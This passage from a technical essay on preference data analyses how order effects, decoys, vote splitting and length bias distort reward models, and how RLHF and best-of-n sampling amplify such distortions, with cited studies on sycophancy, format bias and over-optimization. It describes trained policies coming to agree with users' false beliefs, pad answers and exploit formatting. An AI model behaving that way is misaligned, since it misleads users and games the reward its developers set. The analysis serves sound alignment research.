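The second problem arises only for a model that reads both responses together. Suppose such a model predicts the log-odds that the first response wins as a content difference plus a constant c. If the training data always list the preferred response first, raising c reduces the loss on every example. Raising c from 0 to 5 reduces the loss on a pair with no content difference from 0.69 to 0.007. It also reduces the size of the correction from that label from 0.5 to 0.007, so the model then learns little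 from the content.

A model that scores each response alone cannot use such a constant. It predicts r_A − r_B, so anything it adds to every score cancels, and swapping the two responses exactly reverses the sign. Developers can therefore safely store the preferred response first when they train an ordinary reward model, as long as the judge saw the responses in random order.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) documents how a model that reads both responses can acquire a preference for the first. Kirin trained a small evaluator on the internal activity of a language model as it read pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. The order of the responses was random during training, but in the test the preferred response always came first. An early version of the paper reported an accuracy of 95.2% on this test.

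In a corrected test on 8,552 pairs, the evaluator was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% of the time when it came second. In 75.8% of pairs, it chose the first reply in both orders. Averaging its scores over the two orders gave 64.7% accuracy. The table shows the evaluator's results over five passes through the training data. The offset is the average amount by which its score favored the first reply.

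| Training pass | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy, scores averaged over both orders | First-reply offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The evaluator hardly improved at recognizing the preferred reply after the first pass. The apparent peak and collapse in accuracy came from the offset. Because the training order was random, the offset couldn't help reduce the training loss and eventually disappeared, but it was large in the model selected using the original test. Kirin's results therefore show that an evaluator trained with random order can still have order bias at some stages of training. They don't show what training in a fixed order would do, though the calculation with c suggests that the offset would grow.

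The original paper checked for order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. Scores before and after the swap had a correlation of −0.94, which showed that the evaluator responded to content. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so this check couldn't detect a constant bias toward one position.

Wang and colleagues tested a milder case by training a model to read two responses and explain which was better. They normally added a copy of each pair with the responses and the label swapped. Without the copies, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 88.1% to 86.8%. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 76.1% on the benchmark's hardest conversational comparisons but rose slightly on ordinary conversation and reasoning. The copies also double the number of training examples, so order bias may explain only part of the difference.

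## Whether decoys cancel out or favour one kind of response

When judges see more than two responses at once, a third response can change which of the other two they prefer, even if hardly anyone would choose the third. Randomizing the display order isn't enough to prevent this.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, studied this effect with everyday purchases. In one example, a six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. Adding a third six-pack that costs $1.80 and has a rating of 40 tends to increase sales of the beer rated 50. Nobody has a reason to buy this decoy, because the beer rated 50 is better and costs the same. The decoy is not clearly worse than the $2.60 beer, because it is cheaper. A decoy that costs $3.00 and has a rating of 70 would help the $2.60 beer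 instead.

Huber and colleagues suggest several explanations. The decoy, rated 40, widens the range of quality from 20 points to 30, which may make the 20-point gap between the original two beers seem less important. Shoppers might also compare the beers two at a time and count how often each one wins. The beer rated 50 always beats the decoy, but the $2.60 beer may lose to it on price.

### How a decoy gets into the labels

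People who rank responses may work in a similar way. The annotators for *Cheems* score several responses to the same prompt, compare tied responses in pairs, and combine the results into one ranking.

Suppose a judge ranks the concise router answer, the padded one and the long decoy described earlier, and the decoy lifts the padded answer into first place. If this ranking is split into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did with theirs, the decoy loses both of its pairs, as it should. The remaining pair records only that the padded answer beat the concise one. In a ranking of nine responses, a decoy appears in only eight of the 36 pairs but can influence the other 28.

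A standard reward model couldn't use a record of the decoy, because it scores each response separately. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, call a ranking context-independent if the order of any two items never depends on which other items are present. Sorting by fixed scores always produces such a ranking. They also design models that take the other items into account when scoring each one, so item A can rank above item B when C is present but below B when D is present.

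### Balanced and one-sided decoys

Suppose a padded and a concise response are equally good, and a decoy adds 0.6 to the log-odds of whichever one it resembles. Judges then choose that response 65% of the time. If half the decoys resemble the padded response and half resemble the concise one, the padded response wins 65% of judgments in the first half and 35% in the second, so the overall split stays at 50%. By the symmetry rule, these decoys only flatten the reward. Near zero, the slope of the learned reward gap against the true gap is 1 − tanh²(0.3), so the learned gap between responses of similar quality is about 8% too small.

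If a share q of the decoys help the padded response, it wins

½ + (q − ½) tanh(0.3)

of the judgments. The table gives the results for two equally good responses, and for the router pair, in which the concise answer is truly better by 0.4.

| Share of decoys that help padding | Padded response chosen, equal quality | Reward gained by padding | Concise answer chosen, router pair |
|---|---|---|---|
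| 50% | 50% | 0 | 59% |
| 80% | 59% | 0.35 | 51% |
| 100% | 65% | 0.60 | 45% |

When 80% of the decoys help padding, the concise router answer barely keeps its majority. When all of them do, it loses.

These figures assume a decoy in every list. If only a fifth of the lists contain one, the gain in the 80% case falls from 0.35 to 0.07. Decoys must therefore be common and mostly favour one kind of response to change the reward much.

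Decoy effects usually have to cancel out across different prompts. Judges can see the same two responses in both orders to balance out order effects, but they normally rank a set of responses only once, with whatever decoys it contains. A decoy that helps a padded answer to one question can be offset only by decoys that help concise answers to similar questions. Otherwise, a reward model that reads the prompt can learn a different bias for each subject.

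### How sampling makes decoys one-sided

Developers often sample all the responses for a ranking from a single model. Suppose the model writes 80% of its answers in a padded style and 20% in a concise style, and the same fraction of answers in each style are weak. A weak padded answer is worse than a good padded one in most respects but still offers more background than a concise one, so it tends to favour the padded style. Weak concise answers likewise tend to favour the concise style. Since weak padded answers are four times as common as weak concise ones, about 80% of the decoys favour the padded style.

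Under the table's assumptions, padding then gains 0.35 of reward, although judges who saw the two styles without decoys would choose them equally often. The gain comes from how often the model uses each style. If training on these labels makes padding more common, the next round of sampling will produce even more decoys that favour it.

Decoys can also favour one style when the model uses both equally often. If long explanations are harder for the model to write well, it will produce more weak long answers than weak short ones, and so more decoys for the good long answers.

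### Decoys in human choices

We found no study that measures decoys in reward-model training data, so the argument so far rests on derivation and on analogy with other kinds of choice.

Huber and colleagues asked 153 students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two attributes. Adding a decoy raised the share choosing the option it was meant to help by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. The gain was 13 points when the decoy was worse than that option on the option's weak attribute, but 4 points, and not statistically significant, when it was worse on the option's strong attribute.

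From an even split, a 9.2-point gain corresponds to a context shift of about 0.37 and a 13-point gain to about 0.53, so the 0.6 used above is on the high side. If the effect is average and a fifth of the lists contain decoys, the 80% case would add only about 0.04 to the reward for padding.

Huber and colleagues also had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later without the decoys. The share choosing the option the decoys favoured was 56% with the decoys and 53% without them. The researchers attribute this smaller difference to students repeating their earlier choices.

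Decoys seem to have much less influence when people judge products directly instead of comparing numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies in which people could taste or see the products, or in which at least one attribute had no numerical rating. None showed a decoy effect. In one, adding a diluted grape drink reduced the share choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%, the opposite of a decoy effect, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

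They then offered the same choices with and without numbers.

| Choice | Share choosing the target without a decoy | With a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles, chance of winning as a number | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, chance of winning as a shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Televisions, picture quality as a number | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions, picture quality as a photo | 53% | 35% |

A second gambling study showed the same pattern. A second television study, with about 4,000 people, again found an effect with numbers but none with photos, although many participants appear to have answered at random.

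Frederick and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to judging text. They replicated a decoy effect that other researchers had found, using the original materials, which described quality with both a number and words. The effect disappeared when they removed the number and kept the words. Judges of chatbot responses also compare qualities that are hard to put into numbers, which is a good reason to doubt that decoys affect them much. They may also find it hard to notice that one long answer is worse than another in every respect.

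Annotators may still produce their own numbers by scoring the responses before ranking them, as they do for *Cheems*. In another television study by Frederick and colleagues, participants saw photos and rated their quality. The decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41% among those who rated before choosing, but had no significant effect among those who rated afterwards. A similar study of gambles found no effect even when participants estimated the probabilities first, so the evidence that scoring makes people susceptible to decoys is weak.

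### Decoys in language models' choices

The effect of decoys on language models depends on the model and the choice. *Instructed to Bias* measured how much a decoy changed the share of choices for the product it was meant to help. For Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, that share fell by 18 percentage points when the product was the more expensive one but rose by 20 points when it was the cheaper one. This looks more like a shift toward cheaper products whenever a third option is present than like a decoy effect. In preference data, such a shift could still bias the reward because it always favors the same kind of option.

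Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found more consistent effects when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as recruiters. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while another had six and three. The decoy had two and five, which was worse than the first candidate in both areas but better than the second in patient care. Valkanova and Yordanov tested six occupations and averaged the choices over every order of the candidates. The decoy helped the candidate it resembled in every case except GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer, and even there a decoy with different qualifications had an effect. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the bias. Adding a third candidate who was worse than both of the others made little difference.

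They also describe how decoys could arise by accident. If a database contains both an old and a current CV for the same person, the old one can make the current one look better. An applicant could exploit this by submitting a second, weaker CV. If a model produces many weak answers in one style, its better answers in that style gain the same advantage without anyone intending it.

These experiments presented the options as short lists of attributes, the format in which people also show decoy effects. They don't establish that a language model would respond to a decoy hidden in several paragraphs of prose.

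An added option can also hurt the option it resembles. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. They asked it to classify short texts, such as messages to a bank, and compared the probabilities of the correct label and the strongest wrong one. Adding a label similar to the wrong one shifted the log-odds by 0.10 toward the correct label, and adding a paraphrase of the wrong one shifted them by 0.37. A decoy effect would have shifted them toward the wrong label. The added labels were similar to the wrong label rather than inferior versions of it, so they took some of its probability.

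The added labels typically moved the log-odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 for a model that scored each option independently, compared with 0.70 to 1.10 for a language model that read all the options in one prompt. Language-model judges are therefore probably more affected by such labels when they rank a whole list in one prompt than when they see only two responses at a time.

### When near-copies split the vote

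Similar responses can distort the reward even if judges never change their minds. The extension of the Bradley–Terry model to choosing the best of several options assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that adding an option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two others. Near-copies violate this assumption because they split the votes of people who like that kind of response.

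Xu, Dong and colleagues tested this in *RLHF and IIA* (2023) with answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also served as the annotator, with instructions that favored an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. A reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each training example instead recorded the annotator's choice among one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%.

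The three GPT-4 answers shared about 70% of the votes, or 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer received 30%. A model that gives all the GPT-4 answers the same reward therefore gives the GPT-3.5 answer a reward that is higher by log(30/23.3), or about 0.25. The experiment covers only one prompt, although Xu and colleagues report similar results with others.

They also prove a general result for judges who each prefer one of two styles and don't care which response in that style they get. For example, if a model writes 80% of its answers in one style and judges pick the best of four, the learned reward favors the rarer style unless more than 66% of judges prefer the common one.

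Full rankings avoid this problem. A judge who wants an informative answer ranks all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer, so splitting the rankings into pairs gives each GPT-4 answer its correct 70% win rate. The problem returns if developers record only the best answer and pair it with each other answer. The GPT-3.5 answer then beats a given GPT-4 answer in 30% of the lists and loses to it in 23%.

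*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives another example of a third response reversing the result. In its simulations, a policy trained on data about two responses almost always produced the one most voters preferred. When the data included a third response, the policy almost always produced the other of the original two. This happened because RLHF combined the voters' preferences in a way that, like Borda count, can depend on which other responses are present.

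Sampling many answers in one style can bias the reward in either direction. Answers too weak for anyone to choose can act as decoys and help the common style. If judges pick only the best answer, common-style answers of similar quality split the vote, which helps the rarer style. If judges rank all the answers, the vote doesn't split, so any remaining influence of the weak answers would favor the style the model already uses most.

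## What optimization does to a flattened reward and to a shifted one

A context effect in the labels reaches users only through the policy that developers train on the fitted reward. In the usual training objective, the penalty for drifting from the starting policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and starting policies, divided by the optimization strength λ. For each prompt, the policy that maximizes this objective follows a simple formula:

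new probability of a response = starting probability × exp(λ × reward) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(λ × reward) over the starting policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this policy, but the formula shows the direction in which training changes the probabilities. Z cancels out of the ratio between any two responses' probabilities, so optimization multiplies the odds of one against the other by exp(λ × the gap between their rewards).

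### The padded answer under different rewards

Suppose the starting policy gives the padded router answer 20% of the time and the concise one 80% of the time, and the concise answer's true reward is 0.4 higher. An order effect of 2, with random display order, shrinks that lead to 0.17, or 42% of its true size. A preference for longer text worth 0.7, on its own, puts the padded answer ahead by 0.3. If judges have both biases, the padded answer leads by 0.13.

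| Fitted reward | Lead of the concise answer | Padded share at λ = 4 | Padded share at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.4 | 4.8% | under 0.01% |
| Flattened | 0.17 | 11% | 0.9% |
| Length shift | −0.3 | 45% | 99% |
| Length shift and flattening | −0.13 | 29% | 76% |

Flattening only slows the improvement. The formula contains λ and the reward only as a product, so multiplying every reward by 0.42 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 0.42. Raising λ from 4 to about 9.5 would bring the padded share back down to 4.8%. Developers who choose λ by testing the trained policy may make this correction without learning that the labels had an order effect.

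No positive λ corrects the length shift. The padded share starts at 20% and rises with any optimization, while the average true reward falls from 0.92 to 0.82 at λ = 4 and 0.60 at λ = 20. Flattening a shifted reward delays this damage but doesn't prevent it.

The damage can be worse when the policy has more than two responses to choose from. When judges' bias toward longer answers is proportional to word count, the 400-word answer from the earlier example has the highest fitted score, 2.0, even though its true reward is zero. If the starting policy writes it once in a thousand attempts, it makes up about 1% of responses at λ = 4 and 94% at λ = 20, so the problem would be easy to miss under mild optimization.

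Strong optimization also magnifies small shifts. In the calculation by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, rater strain adds about 0.12 to the reward of a comforting response. They note that the ideal policy multiplies the response's odds by exp(0.12λ), where λ is the inverse of the penalty strength. If the two responses start equally likely, the comforting one's probability rises to 62% at λ = 4 and 92% at λ = 20.

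### Picking the best of several responses

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the starting policy writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect this choice, so flattening has no effect as long as it keeps the responses in the same order.

With four samples, the true reward and the flattened one both pick a padded answer only if all four samples are padded, which happens 0.2% of the time. The shifted reward picks a padded answer unless all four are concise, so it picks one 59% of the time. With 16 samples, this rises to 97%.

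Best-of-n sampling also gives the same result whatever the size of a reversal. With four samples, the padded share would be 59% even if the padded answer led by only 0.001. Under the policy formula with λ = 20, such a small lead would hardly change the share.

### A covariance that predicts the change

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of these results. Their main interest is agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem applies to any behavior one can measure in a response. Let g be 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. Then

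change in the behavior's frequency = Cov(g, exp(λ × reward)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if responses with the behavior tend to have larger values of exp(λ × reward). It is taken over the starting policy's responses, so one can in principle predict the change before any training.

If p is the behavior's starting frequency, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(λ × reward) among responses that show the behavior and m₀ is the average among the rest. For padding under the length shift, p is 0.2. Setting the concise answer's reward to zero makes m₀ equal to 1. At λ = 4, m₁ is exp(1.2) = 3.32 and Z is 0.2 × 3.32 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.46. The change is 0.16 × 2.32 / 1.46 = 0.25, which takes padding from 20% to 45%, as in the table.

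When λ is small, exp(λ × reward) is roughly 1 + λ × reward, and the change is about

λ × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behavior − average reward without it).

At λ = 0.5, this predicts that padding rises by 2.4 percentage points, and the exact figure is 2.5. At λ = 4, it predicts a rise of 19 points, but the exact figure is 25.

Under the approximation, noise uniformly flattens the reward, which multiplies the difference in average reward by a positive constant, so the behavior still moves in the right direction. Bias shifts the reward, which adds to that difference and reverses the direction if the shift opposes the true difference and is larger than it.

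Shapira and colleagues also trace the difference to the labels. If the choice rates fit the Bradley–Terry model, the difference equals the average log-odds that judges choose agreeing responses over correcting ones. The bias they describe favors the user's stance, whatever it is, so a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side of a dispute would still train the reward model to score agreement higher.

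Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correction. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% have log-odds of −4, which means they win about 2% of the time. Judges then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet its average reward is 0.035 lower than that of correction. The approximation predicts that optimization will make agreement rarer, but it does so only for λ below about 0.04. With stronger optimization, agreement becomes more common because the popular agreeing responses gain more probability than the unpopular ones lose.

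The sign can also be wrong if no set of scores fits the choice rates. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses for which the average log-odds favor agreement by 0.32, while the fitted reward favors correction by 0.07. The choice rates in this example are highly inconsistent, however, and Shapira and colleagues prove that the sign is right whenever the average log-odds are large compared with the misfit.

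Best-of-n sampling has its own version of the theorem. Let U be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. If there are no ties, the change in frequency is

n × Cov(g, U^(n−1)).

The formula depends only on ranks. If padded answers fill the top fifth of the ranking, the average of U³ is 0.74 among them and 0.13 among the concise ones. For n = 4, the share of padded answers therefore rises by 4 × 0.16 × 0.61 = 0.39, from 20% to 59%.

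### Rare behaviors and rare high rewards

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting policy shows the behavior half the time and approaches zero when it almost never or almost always does. Optimization has few agreeing responses to promote if the policy already corrects a false belief nearly every time, and it can't increase agreement if the policy always agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification is effectively eliminated when the starting policy assigns high probability to the correct answer, whatever the user believes.

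This protection weakens as optimization gets stronger. Suppose a policy pads one answer in a thousand and padding raises the reward by 0.3. At λ = 4, padding rises to only 0.3% of answers. At λ = 20, its odds grow by a factor of about 400, and it reaches 29%. Only a starting probability of exactly zero protects against padding at every λ.

The direction of the change can also depend on λ. In another of Shapira and colleagues' examples, every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while most corrections have a reward of 0 and a few have a much higher one. If, for instance, 1% of corrections have a reward of 3 and the starting policy agrees half the time, agreement has the higher average reward, and mild optimization raises its share to 70% at λ = 1. At λ = 4 its share falls to 3%, because the rare excellent corrections are weighted by exp(12), which gives them nearly all the probability.

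The reverse can also happen. If the rare high scores belonged to agreeing responses, agreement would fall to 30% at λ = 1 and rise to 97% at λ = 4. A developer who tested only mild optimization would conclude that training reduces sycophancy. The result of strong optimization depends on the highest scores in each group, so average rewards are not enough to predict it.

### Measuring the reward for agreement

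Shapira and colleagues looked for this mechanism in public reward models. In some prompts, the user asked a factual question, such as whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is Yes". In others, the user challenged the model's previous answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

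The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer than when the user suggested one.

They then tested whether the measured difference predicted behavior. Using another model as the starting policy, they applied best-of-n sampling separately to the prompts on which agreement scored higher and to the rest. As n grew, agreement became more common in the first group and less common in the second, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, also agreed with mistaken users more often than its starting model did, but this is weaker evidence because both were existing public models that might differ in other ways.

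The best-of-n result supports the theorem's practical value, since the scores came from one set of responses and the test used another. It is less clear whether the reward models favored agreement itself. The agreeing and correcting responses were generated with different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the agreeing ones may have scored higher for their encouraging style. They didn't control for length either. The policy might then drift toward encouraging or longer responses, with agreement rising only as a side effect. The 30–40% figure also doesn't show how much training would increase sycophancy, because each prompt had equal numbers of agreeing and correcting responses, regardless of how often the policy would normally produce each.

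### Format bias during online training

Zhang and colleagues went on to train policies with the reward models in which they had planted format biases.

In the first experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model scored the responses, and direct preference optimization then trained the Llama model on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. The Llama model already used bold text and lists often, and it used them more after training with any of the four reward models. This happened even with the reward model whose training data contained no responses in either format, possibly because that reward model still slightly favored bold text.

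The second experiment compared offline with online training. The starting policy was a Llama model with much less format bias. The reward model had been trained on extra pairs favoring bold text and lists, so it preferred bold text in 83% of test pairs and lists in 80%. Offline training used all 60,000 prompts at once, while online training split them into three rounds of 20,000. In each online round, the latest policy wrote new responses for the reward model to score.

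After one round, the online policy was about as biased as the offline policy trained on three times as many prompts. By the end of training, it was considerably more biased than the offline policy, as was a policy trained online with PPO. The offline and three-round online runs queried the reward model the same number of times, so extra scoring doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that online methods exploit the bias more efficiently because they keep exploring new responses, and that changing the format is easier than improving the content.

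Another reason may be that Zhang and colleagues reset the starting point after every round, so the penalty applied only to drift from the latest policy. Under the policy formula, three rounds at λ = 2 then have the same effect as one round at λ = 6. With a length shift of 0.3, the padded answer would rise from 20% to 31%, then 45%, then 60%, even though each round looks moderate. With a flattened reward, the same three rounds would move the policy toward the concise answer.

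Much the same happens with length. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier findings that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer responses in the data, and that during training a policy's responses grow steadily longer than those of the model it started from.

### Flattening that differs across prompts

Flattening looks almost harmless in the calculations so far, which assume that it is equal everywhere and that labels are unlimited. If judges are noisier on some prompts than on others, the flattening varies by prompt, and no single λ can correct for it.

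Suppose the labels for half the prompts have no order effect, while an order effect of 2 flattens the gaps on the other half to 0.42 of their size. The policy then drifts too far on the first half and not far enough on the second. When optimization is weak, the gain in true reward on a prompt is proportional to the effective λ, but the drift is proportional to its square. If rewards vary equally on all prompts, and c is the fraction of the gap that remains on the noisier half, the policy achieves

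(1 + c) / √(2(1 + c²))

of the gain that it could have had with the same average drift. For c = 0.42, that is 93%. Even if the labels on half the prompts contained no information at all, the policy would still achieve 71%.

The loss is modest because optimization still moves the policy in the right direction on every prompt. Even a constant order effect causes a little of this loss, since it leaves 42% of a very small reward gap but 61% of a gap of 3. Best-of-n sampling avoids the loss because it compares responses only within a prompt.

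Noise that differs between kinds of response is more dangerous. In the earlier example of judges who rarely checked facts, the accurate but less clear response had a true reward 0.3 higher than its rival's but a fitted reward about 0.1 lower. If the two responses start out equally likely, optimizing the true reward at λ = 20 would raise the accurate response's probability to over 99%, while optimizing the fitted reward lowers it to 11%. Once uneven noise has reversed the order of two responses, optimization magnifies the error just as it would a bias.

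### Overestimated rewards

Limited labels cause a different problem, because some responses score too high by chance and optimization favors them. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to be worse than it looks.

Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and estimation errors add a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 sampling raises the estimated reward by 1.97 but the true reward by only 1.58. If an order effect also flattens the true differences to 0.42 of their size while the errors stay as large as before, the true gain falls to 1.14. Flattening therefore leaves best-of-n sampling unaffected only if there is no estimation error. To undo the loss, developers would need 5.7 times as many labels, the same factor as for detecting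 a small gap.

In this example, increasing n still always raises the true reward, but the true reward can fall if the errors are larger for some responses than for others. Suppose 99% of the starting policy's responses resemble the training data and are scored exactly. The other 1% are unfamiliar, and their true reward is lower by 1. Their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1. These errors average to zero, so they don't favor either group on average.

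Strong optimization still favors the unfamiliar responses. If s is the standard deviation of the errors, the average of exp(λ × error) is exp(λ²s²/2), which is greater than 1 because overestimates raise the average more than underestimates lower it. The unfamiliar share falls to 0.6% at λ = 1, returns to 1% at λ = 2 and rises to 36% at λ = 4, so average true reward improves slightly and then drops. If optimization is strong enough, errors that average to zero can harm the policy in much the same way as a bias. This requires a large pool of responses, because the responses favored at λ = 4 have scores about four standard deviations too high. Only about one in 30,000 unfamiliar responses, or one in three million of all responses, has an error that large.

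Harm begins when λ reaches 2 × gap / s², where the gap is the fitted difference between the groups and s² is the error variance. Since s² is inversely proportional to the number of labels, four times as many labels raise this limit from 2 to 8. A length shift that reverses the order does harm at any λ, however many labels there are. Flattening shrinks the gap to 0.42, which lowers the limit from 2 to 0.84. With unlimited labels, raising λ compensated perfectly for flattening, but with finite labels it also magnifies the errors.

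More labels help only if the errors come from a shortage of labels. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example of a model that has unlimited data but the wrong form. The model is accurate almost everywhere but overestimates outcomes in one small region, which the optimizer then exploits. The resulting false improvement can be arbitrarily large. Training separate models on different halves of the data doesn't reveal the problem, because with unlimited data both halves produce the same model.

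### How much optimization the labels support

Over-optimization occurs when too much optimization lowers the true reward. In a 2023 study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the drift from the starting policy, then declined. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall for methods that train the policy directly on the labels.

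Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear rule for how the turning point depends on the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the greatest possible gain is about

σ√(2 × min(K, log(pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the allowed drift, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given response would be a relevant answer to a new prompt. Allowed drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it grows more slowly, the policy misses possible improvement. If it grows faster, the policy risks over-optimization.

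The test of the dependence on M used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n sampling chose from up to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold reward across dataset sizes, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. The results for this proxy therefore hardly distinguish the two logarithmic rules. Replacing best-of-n sampling with the policy formula gave almost the same results.

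Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with random Bradley–Terry labels, 33.6% of which differed from the gold model's preference. The square-root rule still explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest proxy and 96.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. They suggest the fit was slightly worse because noise takes more labels to average out. These percentages measure how well the rule fits the shape of the growth, so they don't show how much the noise reduced the gold reward.

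The rule suggests how an order effect should change the amount of optimization. An unrecorded order effect of 2 divides the effective number of labels by 5.7. In best-of-n sampling, drift is roughly log n − 1, so n should fall by the same factor. The possible gain falls only slightly, but a developer who kept the old n might optimize past the peak and lose more. This estimate is rough because the theory determines the best drift only up to a constant factor.

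Both the theory and the experiments also use conditions that favor noisy labels. In the proof, each response's score is its expected true reward given all the comparisons, which pulls uncertain scores toward the average. The expected score of the chosen response then equals its expected true reward, so there is no winner's curse. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit doesn't make this adjustment for each response. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues found the best n for each proxy by checking the gold reward. Developers with only a proxy can't see that peak, since the proxy's score keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall.

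## What each test can detect and each remedy can remove

A developer who sees the padded router answer win 57% of its comparisons can't tell from that figure whether it is the better answer. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

context term + sensitivity × true reward gap.

With positive numbers favoring the concise answer, two explanations fit equally well:

- The concise answer is better by 0.4, but judges lean toward length by 0.7: −0.7 + 1 × 0.4 = −0.3.
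- The padded answer is better by 0.6, and judges have no lean but only half the sensitivity: 0 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3.

Both predict that judges choose the concise answer 43% of the time, however many labels the developer collects.

Any rewards and sensitivities can fit the data if the context terms are chosen to match, however many responses there are. A larger reward model doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because it learns from the same choices. A prior belief about the rewards can favor one explanation, but the choice then rests on the prior rather than the labels.

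Developers therefore need to measure something besides the choice, or assume that the context term has a simple form, such as one constant for the first slot. Most remedies combine the two approaches.

### Measurements that separate the explanations

The effect of display order is the easiest to measure. If the same two responses swap places and the choice rate changes, their position must have caused the change. This test only works if the dataset records each response's position. Liu and colleagues point out that relabeling the preferred response as A erases this information, and a dataset that stores only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response also lacks it.

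To test whether judges favor longer responses, an editor could cut the padded router answer from 200 words to 60 without removing any facts, and judges could then compare the two versions. If they pick the longer version 67% of the time, their preference for length is about 0.7 in log-odds. About 70 independent judgments would usually be enough to detect a preference that large, while detecting one of 0.1 would take about 3,100. *Judging the Judges* used expanded answers for the same purpose.

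This test assumes the editor is right that the extra words add nothing. If some readers find the longer version easier to follow, part of the 0.7 is a real difference in quality. People can't resolve that question from the labels, but they can at least read the two versions and debate it.

A similar experiment can detect decoy effects by varying the companion response. Some judges, chosen at random, would see the concise and padded answers next to a weak long answer, and the rest would see them next to a weak short one. If the companion matters, the two groups will choose differently between the concise and padded answers. Random assignment is necessary because the companions in ordinary rankings depend on the prompt, and a prompt that produces many weak long answers may also be one for which a good long answer is best.

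Response times might help to detect uneven attention. In Xing's experiment with rotated bars, participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target angle and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing also measured information in bits, where a fair coin toss carries one bit. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, compared with 0.035 bits for the response time.

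Xing suggests that response times could distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that judges failed to resolve. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because every difference in it was visible on the screen. A judge who never checks a fact may take as long to compare an accurate answer with an inaccurate one as to compare two equally accurate ones. Response times for text also depend on how much there is to read. They seem more useful for finding judges who skim, for example by checking whether a judge favors longer answers more strongly in quick decisions.

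Gaze data have a similar weakness. Each extra second that participants spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, but people may also look longer at an option because they are about to choose it.

A more direct test of attention uses the method from the other half of the bar experiment, in which the experimenter set the size of each difference. A developer could plant factual errors in some good answers and lapses in clarity in others, then count how often judges prefer the original. If judges notice nearly every lapse in clarity but few factual errors, then when they split evenly between two answers, that is weak evidence that the answers are equally accurate.

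### Estimating an order effect

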